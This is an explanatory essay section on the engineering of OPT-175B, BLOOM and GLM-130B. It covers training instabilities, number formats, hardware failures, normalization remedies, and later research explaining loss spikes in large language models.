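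To fit the model on its GPUs, Meta combined Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism with its own open-source Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP). FSDP works like stage 3 of ZeRO, but Zhang and colleagues do not list Microsoft's DeepSpeed among the software they used. Dividing the model's training state among 992 GPUs leaves less than 3 GB on each, so Meta could do without pipeline parallelism and the idle time it causes.

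With this combination, each A100 reached up to 147 teraFLOP/s, or 47 percent of its peak. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) puts this about 17 percent above Nvidia's published speed on similar hardware. That percentage matches a comparison with Megatron-Turing NLG, a model three times the size, which ran at 126 teraFLOP/s. Nvidia's tests with models closer to GPT-3's size had reached 148 and 153 teraFLOP/s, so Meta roughly equalled Nvidia's speed.

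The result also bears on whether stage 3 of ZeRO would work better with tensor parallelism, which Nvidia's researchers had left open. Meta's similar combination ran more than three times as fast as ZeRO alone did in Nvidia's test on 1,536 GPUs, although Meta used fewer GPUs. Evidently, a laboratory with good engineers could use one part of Megatron-LM and replace the rest.

### About ten false starts

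Meta's engineers spent the first month on about ten runs that they abandoned. They started with settings from their lab's other work, then lowered the weight decay, moved toward the settings in the GPT-3 paper, and tried different limits on the size of the gradient. They often returned to an earlier configuration. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes that quotes the logbook, explains that a bug in the code that split layers across GPUs wasted some of these runs. Nvidia had published this way of splitting layers two years earlier, but Meta still had to make it work in its own code.

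Before the long run began, the engineers tested their code and different mixtures of text on smaller models in what they called "kitchen-sink" runs. These runs exposed serious problems with the dataset. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, some parts of the Pile caused spikes in the size of the gradient, so Meta left them out.

Small tests were less useful for choosing hyperparameters. Settings that worked for a small model were not always right for a large one, and Susan Zhang said that many of the problems were hard to reproduce at smaller scale. The team had no time to test each setting separately at full size. The abstract of another of her talks, in Fu's *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77* (2023), describes the experimentation as "rather haphazard" for this reason. According to the course notes, the engineers tried some comparisons but eventually followed other teams' published settings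 as closely as they could. OpenAI's recipe was valuable to Meta because it replaced experiments that the team had no time to run.

Run 11, the first serious attempt at a full run, used the team's best guesses but soon became unstable. The engineers stopped and restarted it several times and changed parts of the model. In the feed-forward blocks, they replaced GeLU with ReLU, a simpler function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *lessons from opt logbook*, one reader's notes on the project, attributes the choice of ReLU to trouble with swish, a smooth function similar to GeLU, in mixed precision. The engineers also switched to learned token positions, which GPT-3 uses. They eventually abandoned run 11 and began run 12, which produced the final model.

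### Keeping the loss under control

Run 12 was unstable too. When its loss diverged, the engineers restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate. This usually worked, but the run could diverge again if they did not go back far enough, and going back too far meant they lost more training progress than necessary.

Meta's team found two warning signs that helped them choose which checkpoint to restart training from. One was the loss scale, the factor that protects small gradients in FP16. When a gradient becomes too large for the format, the software skips that update and usually halves the factor, then raises it again after a series of successful updates. In Meta's run, the factor sometimes collapsed toward zero around the time the loss diverged. The other was a sharp rise in the overall size of the activations in the model's last layer.

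Zhang and colleagues report this as a correlation, but the number format suggests how the signs are connected. If activations keep growing, gradients overflow repeatedly and the software keeps reducing the factor. Once the factor drops below 1, it shrinks the gradients instead of enlarging them, so more of the small ones round to zero and the parts of the model that depend on them stop learning. The team therefore restarted from checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations shrank instead of growing without limit. This rule did not explain why the activations had grown, which researchers have since tried to do.

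The engineers also tried several other remedies during the run:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Reduced the gradient limit from 1.0 to 0.3 early in training | Improved stability |
| Replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | Loss soon stopped improving, so the team went back to Adam |
| Reset the loss scale | Rescued the run after some divergences but not others |
| Installed a newer version of Megatron-LM | Reduced the growth of activations and increased speed |

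Adam divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so shrinking every gradient by the same proportion would change almost nothing. Lowering the gradient limit helps mainly by keeping an unusually large gradient from dominating Adam's running averages. SGD has no such averages and moves each weight in proportion to its current gradient. With a single learning rate for the whole model, weights with small gradients barely move, which may be why the loss stalled.

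Open code also let Meta benefit from improvements Nvidia made to Megatron-LM while Meta was using it. The newer version made Meta's run faster and more stable. A team that had written its own code from Nvidia's 2019 paper would have had to find the improvement itself.

Meta may have made its task harder by departing from OpenAI's recipe. Its peak learning rate was twice GPT-3's, and its batch was more than a third smaller. A smaller batch gives a noisier gradient, which usually calls for a lower learning rate. But these choices don't fully explain the difficulty. Meta also trained a 66-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.8 × 10⁻⁴, close to what OpenAI's list of settings implies for that size. According to Teague, it was even less stable than the larger model.

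Using FP16 was a clearer mistake. Meta's A100s also supported BF16, which rarely needs loss scaling and which BigScience chose for BLOOM. Teague's notes describe not using it as an oversight. OpenAI's V100s did not support BF16, so copying OpenAI's methods would not have led Meta to the better choice. BF16 might not have stopped Meta's activations from growing, but it would probably have kept the loss scale from collapsing.

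Meta did take some precautions with FP16. To average gradients over N GPUs, a program normally adds them up and divides by N. The sum can become too large for FP16, but dividing by N first can make small gradients round to zero. Meta's code divided by √N before the addition and again afterwards, which reduces both risks. Tricks like this, which a paper can easily omit, are easy to copy from a program.

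### What the logbook made public

Zhang and colleagues say that papers on earlier models generally left out such day-to-day accounts. They suggest that laboratories could not afford to test which of their changes during a run had mattered, and so had little to report with confidence. Meta published its changes anyway. It also described metaseq as the definitive record of how it had built the model, because the code includes details that the team had left out because it considered them standard or had not noticed them. Both kinds of detail are very close to the tacit knowledge that Collins found among laser builders.

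On Hacker News, an online forum for programmers, the user nharada called the logbook "the true secret sauce", meaning the tricks that laboratories do not usually publish. An earlier record of this kind, BigScience's account of its 2021 experiments, is included in ML Engineering's list *Publicly available training LLM/VLM logbooks* (2024).

A later team could learn from the logbook which warning signs to watch for and which remedies had failed. But the team could not be sure that the successful remedies would work on a different model, because Meta often made several changes close together and never ran the alternatives for comparison. The engineers made most decisions by arguing among themselves rather than by running planned experiments.

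### Faulty machines

Meta rented its GPUs from a cloud provider, apparently Microsoft's Azure, and many of them failed. Zhang and colleagues count at least 35 manual restarts caused by hardware failures over two months. Each time, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. The team replaced more than 100 servers in total. Zhang and colleagues estimate from the difference between the number of servers replaced and the number of manual restarts that the software restarted the run automatically at least 70 more times.

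That estimate assumes roughly one replaced server per restart. The logbook entry "Replaced node-[1,39] in cloud UI" suggests that some restarts may have involved more than one, which would make the true number lower. Still, failures were routine. If each server held eight GPUs, as is usual, the run used 124 servers at a time, and Meta replaced nearly that many before the run ended.

The engineers learned to keep spare machines ready, which probably explains why some accounts give 1,024 GPUs and others 992, a difference of four servers. In the same Hacker News discussion, another reader quoted an entry in which the provider accidentally deleted the entire cluster while trying to add more spares.

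### Thirty-four days of computing in nine weeks

A web page about the model, *OPT-175B*, cites a total of 4.3 × 10²³ operations from Meta's final update on the project. At Meta's reported speed, the run should have taken

4.3 × 10²³ / (992 × 147 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.95 million seconds

or 34 days. The total is higher than the 3.15 × 10²³ given by the usual formula of six operations per parameter and token. Counting eight, which includes the repeated forward pass, gives 4.2 × 10²³. Meta's total therefore seems to include each of the 300 billion tokens only once. Any work that the GPUs did and then lost in a restart comes on top of the 34 days.

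The run lasted 63 calendar days, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, so useful computing took up about 54 percent of the time. Susan Zhang has said it lasted 56 days, which would raise the share to 61 percent. The extra week may be run 11, which the team abandoned, but the page has no explanation for the difference.

The gap of 29 days was expensive. The engineers wrote in the logbook that letting the machines sit idle cost $2,500 an hour, which would come to about $1.7 million over the whole gap. It has several causes, and no published figure divides the time among them:

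- Hardware failures stopped the run and cost the work done since the last checkpoint.
- Divergences forced the team to go back and repeat good work as well as bad.
- Run 11 used up time without contributing to the final model, if the 63 days include it.
- The average speed was probably lower than 147 teraFLOP/s, which Zhang and colleagues give as a maximum. At 130, the computing alone would have taken 39 days.

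Hardware failures alone could explain the gap only if each of the about 105 restarts had delayed training by an average of 6.6 hours. Some manual restarts may well have taken that long, but automatic ones should have been much quicker. The other causes must account for the rest of the gap, and a more experienced team could have reduced most of them.

Meta's later record suggests that experience also affects how much time is lost to each hardware failure. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 newer GPUs. The run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, 419 of them unplanned, but was active about 90 percent of the time, so each interruption lost roughly 17 minutes. At that rate, 105 restarts of OPT-175B would have taken a little over a day in total.

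Meta had less practice at dealing with hardware failures in 2021, and its machines were also less reliable. OPT-175B had a hardware restart about once every 14,000 GPU-hours, while Llama had an unplanned interruption about once every 50,000. The comparison is imperfect because the Llama project had far more people and money, and part of its advantage came from tools that five engineers could not have built in three months. But a team that already had such tools, which neither the GPT-3 paper nor Megatron-LM provided, could probably have avoided most of the time lost to hardware in 2021.

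The gap also leaves out the month of false starts and the smaller models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that training OPT-175B emitted 75 tons of carbon, and that including preliminary tests, smaller models and downtime would roughly double that figure. A follower that budgeted only for the final run would have needed about twice the resources it had planned for.

### How close it came to GPT-3

Zhang and colleagues compared OPT-175B with GPT-3 on 16 standard language tests, using OpenAI's prompts. Without worked examples in the prompt, the two models had similar average scores. OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tests and did worse on three. On the other three, scores in both model families varied unpredictably with model size, probably because those tests contain only 56 to 277 questions.

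The results with worked examples were less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues call the average scores similar in their text, but in a chart caption they describe OPT as behind GPT-3. On MultiRC, a reading test, the OPT models were consistently worse. Learning from a few examples was the main subject of the GPT-3 paper, so this ability matters more than most for a replication.

Some of the shortfall may come from the way Meta ran the tests. When its researchers ran MultiRC on GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, they could not reproduce OpenAI's published scores. They left this test out of their averages, along with another on which the OPT models always did better than GPT-3.

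OPT-175B was better than GPT-3 at recognizing hate speech, scoring 0.81 against 0.67 in one version of the test, but it was also more likely to produce toxic text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that unmoderated social media discussions in the training data contributed to both. The model also tended to repeat itself and get stuck in loops. When given a direct instruction, it often wrote a conversation that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out.

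Users' reports of OPT-175B were less favorable than its benchmark results. Ben Cottier, who studied how other laboratories caught up with GPT-3, counted OPT-175B as a successful replication and attributed its lower cost mainly to better GPUs. Readers objected that practitioners often found it much worse than GPT-3, and sometimes worse than the much smaller GPT-NeoX-20B. One of them added that the comparison with GPT-3 might be unfair, because the version people used in 2022 was very different from the 2020 model.

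Cottier doubted that this explained the problem, because Meta had mostly compared OPT-175B's results on standard tests with the scores in OpenAI's 2020 paper. He conceded that if he were starting again, he probably wouldn't call OPT-175B a successful replication. He is right about the scores, but the disappointed users may have had a later version of GPT-3 in mind. By 2022 OpenAI had trained versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions, and anyone who compared OPT-175B with one of those would have found it worse even if Meta had copied the original perfectly. The complaints are also secondhand impressions, not measurements.

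OPT-175B closely matches GPT-3's design and approximately matches its benchmark scores, but it is unclear whether it works as well in ordinary use. If it was worse, the training text is a likely reason, because OpenAI had withheld its dataset and Meta had to assemble a different, smaller one. The repeated divergences and cuts to the learning rate may also have hurt the model, but Meta could not afford a second run to find out.

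## BLOOM and GLM-130B

Two research groups trained open models of GPT-3's scale in the first half of 2022. The BigScience workshop, which grew out of an idea at the company Hugging Face, produced BLOOM. It has 176 billion parameters and covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Tsinghua University in Beijing and the start-up Zhipu AI produced GLM-130B, which has 130 billion parameters and covers English and Chinese. Both groups had access to OpenAI's recipe and to Nvidia's and Microsoft's code, but their first training runs at this size diverged, and each group spent months learning how to prevent it.

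### Megatron-DeepSpeed and its authors

BigScience trained BLOOM with stage 1 of ZeRO and with Megatron-DeepSpeed, the combination of Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed that Smith and colleagues had used for Megatron-Turing NLG. Megatron-LM includes fused kernels, GPU programs that perform several steps in a row without writing the intermediate results to memory. Nvidia's researchers had found that these kernels made training 19 percent faster for a model of GPT-3's size.

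BigScience worked on its own copy of the code and changed it where BLOOM did not fit. BLOOM covers many languages, so its vocabulary has about 250,000 entries, five times as many as GPT-3's. As a result, the embedding layer, the table that converts tokens into numbers, takes 7.2 GB, compared with 4.9 GB for an ordinary layer. Dividing the layers as usual would have filled the GPUs at the two ends of the pipeline while 95 percent of the GPUs had memory to spare. The engineers made the software count the embedding as a layer at each end, so it divided 72 layers instead of 70.

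The people who had written the code also helped BigScience use it. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* thanks Microsoft's DeepSpeed developers for many weeks of work on the project's needs and for practical advice before and during training. Nvidia's Megatron-LM team answered many questions, and the PyTorch developers fixed bugs. The six outsiders thanked by name include Samyam Rajbhandari and Jeff Rasley, whose names come first on the ZeRO paper, and Deepak Narayanan, who led Nvidia's study of how to combine the three kinds of parallelism. GENCI, the French agency that provided the computing time, also credits experts from Microsoft and Nvidia.

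This resembles what Collins found among laser builders. Rajbhandari, Rasley and Narayanan had already published their methods in papers and code, and Hugging Face had more than half a dozen full-time employees who could study both. Those employees still relied on advice from people who had trained such models. They may not have needed it, since a team will accept free expert help even if it could manage alone. Tsinghua's team also used Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, and its account mentions no help from the developers of either. A parallel computing group at Tsinghua helped the team get the pipeline working, but the project suffered repeated delays.

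### The 104-billion-parameter trials

In 2021, while BigScience was still developing features for its final model, its engineers tested what would go wrong at a larger size. According to their notes, *tr8-104B-wide*, they expected instability above 100 billion parameters and tried to provoke it. They could do this by making the model unusually deep or unusually wide, and they chose width. The model had 32 layers with a width of 16,384, a width-to-depth ratio of 512, when 150 to 200 was normal for Nvidia's models. They did not intend to complete the training.

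Most of the starting settings came from GPT-3, including the peak learning rate of 0.6 × 10⁻⁴, the weight decay of 0.1 and the gradient limit of 1.0. In the notes, the learning-rate schedule runs for 126,953,125 sequences of 2,048 tokens, exactly the 260 billion tokens in OpenAI's paper. But β₂ started at 0.999 instead of GPT-3's 0.95. BigScience later switched to 0.95 because the model learned faster with it.

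The unusual shape also wasted memory. The engineers used an older part of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, with four 32 GB V100s in each server. They counted 18 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimizer data, or about 1.9 terabytes in total. Twenty pipeline stages of four GPUs could have held that, but 32 layers do not divide evenly into 20 stages, so they planned for 32. One copy of the model then occupied 128 GPUs with 4.1 terabytes of memory, more than twice what it required.

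BigScience published the results as they came in. *tr8-104B-logs* (2021) shows uploads by 24 September 2021, and outsiders could follow the loss with a delay of about an hour. File names in *tr8-104B-exp08* show that experiment 8 ran on 10 and 11 October. Those in *tr8-104B-exp11* show that experiment 11 began on 18 October and started at least six times in five days, once 39 minutes after the previous start. Some of these restarts were probably routine, because the engineers ran long experiments as a chain of shorter jobs.

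The model's loss kept diverging, and different hyperparameters did not help. When the engineers returned to an earlier checkpoint, the run usually failed again later. Corby Rosset, a contributor, suggested a version of the attention calculation that was less prone to numerical errors, and the engineers added it to their code for this model. They also prepared a curriculum that would start with sequences of 64 tokens and lengthen them to 2,048 over the first half of the run. The team later credited other remedies instead of these two.

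While experimenting with an open library called bitsandbytes, the engineers noticed that its embedding layer included a layer normalization. They added one to their own model, between the embedding and the first ordinary layer, and training became much more stable. Two saved folders in BigScience's *tr8b-104B-debug2* are named emb-norm-6.6k and emb-norm-14.6k. The numbers presumably refer to weight updates, in which case a model with the extra normalization trained for at least 14,600 of them.

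Hugging Face nevertheless calls the 104-billion-parameter model, the product of several months of work, "a complete failure". The work did expose problems on a model that BigScience could abandon, but it did not establish their cause. The team suspected FP16 but could not test BF16 on its V100s, and it had deliberately chosen a model shape that might itself cause trouble. OpenAI's finding that shape hardly matters concerned the loss of much smaller models, not the stability of very large ones.

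### BLOOM's final run

BigScience decided to give up FP16 for its final model because of the failed trial and advice from the Microsoft and Nvidia teams, which had reached the same conclusion after training their 530-billion-parameter model. BigScience knew by January 2022 that it would get A100s, but DeepSpeed still lacked a suitable optimizer for BF16. Olatunji Ruwase, a DeepSpeed developer, wrote one that month.

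Ruwase's new optimizer dealt with BF16's low precision by adding up the gradients from many microbatches in FP32. BF16 keeps so few digits that 256 + 1 comes out as 256, so a sum kept in BF16 would lose small gradients. BigScience could use BF16 because an author of the open code extended that code for the project. A laboratory that had downloaded DeepSpeed a few months earlier would have had to write the optimizer itself.

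Hugging Face describes the two months before training started as the hardest of the project. The engineers did not get the A100s until the last moment, and the new optimizer still had bugs. When they first ran the program on all 48 servers, it hung, which it had not done at smaller scale. To fix this, they had to make the processors wait for each GPU to finish its previous instructions before sending new ones, and split the optimizer's data into smaller groups.

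According to BigScience (2022), BLOOM's training began on 11 March 2022 on 384 of the 416 A100s reserved on Jean Zay, with the other 32 kept as spares. Hugging Face called the run "surprisingly smooth". The loss spiked once and soon recovered on its own. One or two GPUs failed each week, and training restarted automatically on a spare server. The software saved a 2.3-terabyte checkpoint every three hours, so each failure lost an average of an hour and a half of training, which added up to one to two days over the whole run. A bug in PyTorch and a shortage of disk space caused several stops of 5 to 10 hours.

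BLOOM's final run needed much less attention than Meta's engineers had given OPT-175B. Usually one person watched it. The engineers lived in Europe and on Canada's west coast, so someone was normally awake. The supercomputer's scheduling software allowed only the person who had started a job to stop it, which the team had not expected. They built a workaround so that colleagues could intervene when that person was absent.

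A comparison with Meta gives a rough measure of the improvement. At BigScience's best speed of 156 teraFLOP/s per GPU, Nvidia's formula puts the computing time at

8 × (366 × 10⁹) × (176 × 10⁹) / (384 × 156 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.6 million seconds

or 100 days. BigScience reports about 1.08 million GPU-hours in total, which is 118 days on 384 GPUs, or 108 if the count includes the spares. Useful computing therefore took up 85 to 92 percent of the time, compared with about 54 percent for OPT-175B.

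Part of the difference was luck with hardware. BigScience had one or two failures a week on 384 GPUs, or one every 32,000 to 65,000 GPU-hours, while Meta had a hardware restart about every 14,000. BigScience also avoided the divergences that repeatedly forced Meta to go back to earlier checkpoints.

BigScience made several changes at once, so it is hard to say which of them prevented instabilities in BLOOM's training. Compared with the 104-billion-parameter model, BLOOM had a new number format (BF16), a more usual shape, multilingual text and a different way of encoding token positions. It also kept the normalization after the embedding. The team had found in experiments with 1.3-billion-parameter models that this normalization made models worse at tasks for which they had seen no examples, but used it as a precaution. It later acknowledged that BF16 might have made the normalization unnecessary,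 which it could not test with a single large run.

Preparing for BLOOM's final training run used more resources than the run itself. BigScience estimates that the final run produced only 37 percent of the emissions from all the project's computing on Jean Zay. Other training runs and model tests produced the rest. Meta had estimated the final run's share for OPT-175B at about half.

### GLM-130B's failed trials

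*GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually frank account of what went wrong in the Tsinghua project. (The first author is not the Zeng who led the PanGu-α paper.) The team began in December 2021 by surveying models such as GPT-3 and Gopher, but found little about how their developers had trained them or what problems they had met.

GLM-130B follows GPT-3 less closely than BLOOM does. It was trained to fill in missing passages using the text on both sides, whereas GPT-3 uses only the text that comes before. About 5 percent of its training consisted of language tasks with instructions. But its developers took the model's width of 12,288 from GPT-3 and used the same Adam settings, weight decay and gradient limit. They chose 130 billion parameters so that the model would fit on one server with eight 40 GB GPUs. Its weights take up 260 GB in a 16-bit format, while GPT-3's would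 be too large for that server.

The first attempt came in January 2022, on a small number of donated GPUs. The researchers soon found that they had "significantly underestimated the technical difficulties" of training at this size, although the university had already trained GLM models of up to 10 billion parameters. Machines failed at random, the program used more memory than expected, and the model did not converge. The researchers spent part of February debugging the newly released versions of Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed.

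By March the team still had no sponsor for the full run, so it tested its program on borrowed hardware, including Huawei's Ascend 910 chips and two other types of Chinese processor. Each needed its own changes to the code. On one system the processors had so little memory that the model needed a very long pipeline. Keeping that pipeline busy required batches of up to 12,000 sequences, almost eight times as large as GPT-3's, and the model learned poorly with batches that large.

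Some of the apparent instability came from ordinary bugs. The Tsinghua team's own program for feeding in text did not save its random state properly, so training could not resume exactly from a checkpoint. In April a trial diverged after a week. The researchers found that different stages of the pipeline had used different random states, so the text the model received did not match the tokens it was supposed to predict. BigScience had used Megatron-LM's program for this job. Tsinghua probably needed a new one because its model learned by filling in gaps, and it lost part of the benefit of the open code as a result. Tsinghua University's blog post *GLM-130B* (2022) lists "numerous mistakes we ourselves made" among the team's problems.

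Other failures came from the model's design, specifically where it normalized its activations. Each block takes in a running total of the earlier blocks' outputs and adds its own output to it. Pre-LN, the usual arrangement, normalizes only the copy of the total that enters each block. The older Post-LN normalizes the total itself after every addition. Sandwich-LN, from Tsinghua's earlier image model CogView, is Pre-LN with a second normalization at the end of each block. None of the three kept the model stable, and more than 30 trials at this scale failed.

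The team finally chose DeepNorm, a variant of Post-LN that Microsoft researchers had published in March 2022. For a model with N layers it calculates

new total = LayerNorm(√(2N) × old total + output of the block)

and divides the initial values of several weight matrices by √(2N). GLM-130B has 70 layers, so the factor is about 11.8. At the start of training, each block therefore changes the total only slightly, and the normalization prevents the total from growing without limit. Megatron-LM's initialization, which Meta copied, divides by the same √(2N) but leaves the total unnormalized. In a direct comparison, the gradients with DeepNorm were smaller than with Sandwich-LN and did not spike early in training.

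According to the team's timeline, the model still diverged after the change to DeepNorm, and training succeeded once the team also calculated the softmax in FP32. The softmax is the step in which attention turns its scores into percentages. In a large model, the scores can exceed FP16's limit. The team had previously tried a rearranged calculation from CogView to keep the scores small, but found that it no longer needed that method after the switch to FP32.

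### Keeping FP16

Zeng and colleagues knew that BigScience had switched to BF16, but they kept FP16 for everything except the softmax, the optimizer data and the master copy of the weights. In their tests BF16 used about 15 percent more GPU memory, because the software had to add up gradients in FP32. The extra memory mattered more to them than to BigScience because their A100s had 40 GB each, half as much as BigScience's. They also wanted people with older GPUs that lack BF16 to be able to run the model.

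With FP16, the loss spiked more and more often as training went on. The team found that the gradient usually grew suddenly a few updates before a collapse, and that most of this growth came from the embedding layer. Early in training, that layer's gradient fluctuated widely and was often several orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers. According to the timeline, its size exceeded 170 in trials that would not converge, when the limit for the whole model was 1.0.

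Researchers working on image models had solved a similar problem by not training the first layer at all. A language model has to learn its embedding, so Zeng and colleagues reduced the gradient instead, with a method from CogView that takes one line of code:

embedding = α × embedding + (1 − α) × detach(embedding)

The function detach returns the same numbers but makes the software treat them as constants when it calculates gradients. The two parts add up to the original embedding, which leaves the model's output unchanged. Only the first part passes a gradient back, so the embedding layer receives α times its normal gradient. The team set α to 0.1.

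Their evidence is a chart of training runs in which this setting removed most of the spikes. The chart supports the claim that the method works, at least for this model, but does not explain why. Adam largely cancels a constant reduction in the gradient, so the embedding should change about as fast as before.

Gradient clipping is a likely explanation. When the embedding's gradient reaches 170 and the limit for the whole model is 1.0, the software divides every layer's gradients by about 170, so an erratic embedding gradient disrupts learning throughout the model. If the embedding's gradient were ten times smaller, the software would divide by only about 17. Smaller gradients are also less likely to overflow in FP16. Both explanations are inferences from how the software works, and Zeng and colleagues tested neither.

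The GLM-130B paper is also inconsistent about when the team began using embedding gradient shrink. The main text presents it as part of the setup and reports that a further reduction in the gradient helped with three late divergences. In the timeline, the team reduces α "from 1 to 0.1" in response to spikes later in training. Since α = 1 leaves the gradient unchanged, that would mean the run started without the remedy. If so, DeepNorm and the FP32 softmax contributed more to stability early in the run than the main text suggests.

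Zhipu AI offered the computing time on 26 April, and training ran from 6 May to 3 July on 768 A100s. The run diverged only three times, although hardware failures stopped it many times. After more than 20,000 updates, nearly halfway through, the team noticed that it had been using the wrong selection of instruction tasks. It corrected the selection and continued.

### The same weak points, different remedies

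| | OPT-175B | BLOOM | GLM-130B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | FP16 | BF16 | FP16, with the softmax in FP32 |
| Normalization | Pre-LN | Pre-LN, and once after the embedding | DeepNorm |
| Main remedies | Manual changes during the run | BF16 and the extra normalization | DeepNorm, FP32 softmax and a smaller embedding gradient |
| Trouble with the loss in the final run | Repeated divergences | One spike, which recovered | Three late divergences |
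| GPUs | 992 | 384 | 768 |
| Length of the run | 63 days | 108–118 days | 58 days |
| Computing time at the reported speed | 34 days | 100 days | 46 days |
| Share of the time spent on useful computing | 54% | 85–92% | 80% |

BigScience and Tsinghua both had problems with the embedding layer and the attention calculation, and both calculated the softmax in FP32 as one remedy. The two teams used different models, data and machines, which suggests that the problems come from the size of the model and the 16-bit format, and that most laboratories would have met them at this scale. BigScience trained all of its smaller BLOOM models, up to 7.1 billion parameters, in FP16, which supports this explanation.

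GLM-130B also shows that BigScience's conclusion about FP16 was too strong. Hugging Face writes that training huge models in FP16 "is a no-no", yet Tsinghua used it for a full run of 400 billion tokens and had far fewer divergences than Meta. But the run required DeepNorm, a special softmax and close attention to the embedding, and it still diverged three times. BF16, which BigScience chose, was simpler for a laboratory whose GPUs supported it and had memory to spare.

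Tsinghua's team also tested the extra normalization and found it almost equivalent to shrinking the gradient. The team chose to shrink the gradient because BigScience had reported that the normalization harmed performance. BigScience had seen this harm in models with 1.3 billion parameters, and it questioned whether results at that size carry over to much larger models. Still, the published result gave Tsinghua a basis for choosing between two working remedies without training another large model.

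The teams also disagreed about how to encode token positions. BigScience found that ALiBi, which weakens attention between distant tokens, worked better than rotary embeddings. In Tsinghua's tests on a model with 110 million parameters, rotary embeddings gave lower error, and ALiBi could be slower. Both results may be correct for the models concerned, but another laboratory would still have had to run its own test after reading both papers.

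The finished models differ more in quality than in stability. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GLM-130B answered 44.8 percent correctly, GPT-3 43.9 percent and BLOOM 32.1 percent. BLOOM's training was split among many more languages, which probably explains part of the gap, and the normalization after its embedding may explain some of the rest.

### Whether Tsinghua gained time from BigScience's notes

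BigScience's record of its 104-billion-parameter trial was public about three months before Tsinghua's project began. ML Engineering calls such logbooks one of the best sources for learning to handle instability. Yet the Tsinghua team found little public information when it surveyed the subject in December 2021, so the team either missed BigScience's notes or learned little from them at that stage. Through the winter it relied mainly on methods from CogView, its own earlier model. It tried adding a normalization after the embedding only in April 2022, after large embedding gradients had stopped several trials from converging.

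If the researchers had started with that normalization in January, they might have avoided some of the failures of the next three months, though this would probably have saved them only weeks. Bugs in their own program would still have ruined some trials, and BigScience's notes could not have helped with random hardware failures or the different Chinese processors. The main run would not have begun much sooner either, because the team had no GPUs for it until Zhipu AI's offer in late April.

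Meta's paper and logbook appeared in the same week that GLM-130B's training began, too late to affect the design, though they could still have helped during the run. Zeng and colleagues criticize Meta's practice of skipping data and adjusting settings by hand, but they tried both when their own loss spiked and found that each sometimes worked.

The notes may have affected the quality of the run more than its date. Tsinghua had the GPUs for only 60 days, and its researchers, following DeepMind's advice, wanted to train on as many tokens as possible in that time. GLM-130B matched GPT-3's score on MMLU only after about 300 billion tokens and passed it in the last 100 billion, about a quarter of the run. With a few more divergences like Meta's, Tsinghua could have run out of time before completing that last quarter.

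## What labs had to learn about stable training, and how much is now published

The labs that followed GPT-3 had to learn five kinds of know-how that they could not get from OpenAI's paper or the open code. Researchers have since published much of it, but most of it appeared too late to be used in the models of 2021 and 2022.

| Kind of know-how | Example from 2021–2022 | In print by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
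| Numerical stability | BigScience's 104-billion-parameter model diverged in FP16 | Several tested remedies and partial explanations |
| Diagnosis of faulty hardware | Meta replaced more than 100 servers during one run | Software that restarts a run automatically, with less guidance on finding the cause |
| Fitting the code to a cluster | BLOOM's program hung when it first ran on all 48 servers | Methods and examples that each laboratory has to adapt |
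| Data problems that appear only at scale | A fault in Tsinghua's data program ruined a trial after a week | Large public datasets and a few ways to trace bad text |
| Judgment about restarts | Meta's run diverged again when the engineers did not go back far enough | Detailed records, but no tested rule |

### Explanations from 2023

In 2022, Google's engineers found an early clue to the cause of loss spikes while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) reports that the loss spiked dozens of times. Each time, the engineers restarted from about 100 updates before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of text, and the spike did not return. When they later trained on the skipped text, it caused no trouble. The text alone could not have caused the spikes, so the model must also have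 been in a vulnerable state when it reached that text.

Molybog and colleagues, who worked at Meta, attributed this state to Adam. Adam divides the average of a parameter's recent gradients by the square root of the average of their squares. Normally the gradients vary from batch to batch, and positive and negative values largely cancel in the first average but not in the second. If the gradients are equal in size and random in sign, GPT-3's settings give a typical ratio of about 0.23. If they all have the same sign, the ratio rises to 1, and Adam moves the parameter more than four times as far. When this happens to many parameters at once, the model takes a very large step that, according to the theory, no longer leads toward a lower loss.

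The evidence came from four training runs. Models with 7 and 30 billion parameters did not diverge, one with 65 billion was moderately unstable, and one with 546 billion had prominent spikes. Most of those spikes disappeared within about a dozen updates without intervention. The runs do not isolate the effect of size, because the largest model also used a batch 32 times as large as the smallest model's. Molybog and colleagues acknowledged that confirming their theory would require a similar run with a different optimizer. That would be hard, since Meta's engineers had tried a different optimizer on OPT-175B and the model soon stopped improving.

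Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023), in *Spike No More*, looked for the cause in the model's starting values. They assumed that spikes come from a sudden growth of the gradient and calculated how much each block can enlarge it. A block normalizes its input by dividing it by its standard deviation σ, and the backward pass includes the same division. For a feed-forward block, the gradient can grow by a factor of at most

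1 + C × σ₁ × σ₂ / σ

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the block's two matrices and C depends on their dimensions. A small σ therefore makes large gradients possible. In the first layers, σ is close to the standard deviation of the embeddings, which is tiny in the usual setup of programs such as Megatron-LM. The original Transformer, the 2017 design on which GPT-3 is based, multiplied the embeddings by the square root of the width, but later programs dropped this step.

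For a model with GPT-3's dimensions and the usual starting values, the formula gives an upper limit of about 47 in the first layer. Restoring the multiplication reduces it to about 1.4. The actual growth may be much smaller than either limit.

Takase and colleagues tested four setups on models with 350 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The usual setup and Tsinghua's method of shrinking the embedding gradient both produced spikes. The restored multiplication and BigScience's normalization after the embedding both prevented them. At 13 billion parameters and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the usual setup failed after about 10,000 updates, while the model with larger embeddings kept improving. Both setups worked at a third of that rate, but the model with larger embeddings was better when trained at the higher rate.

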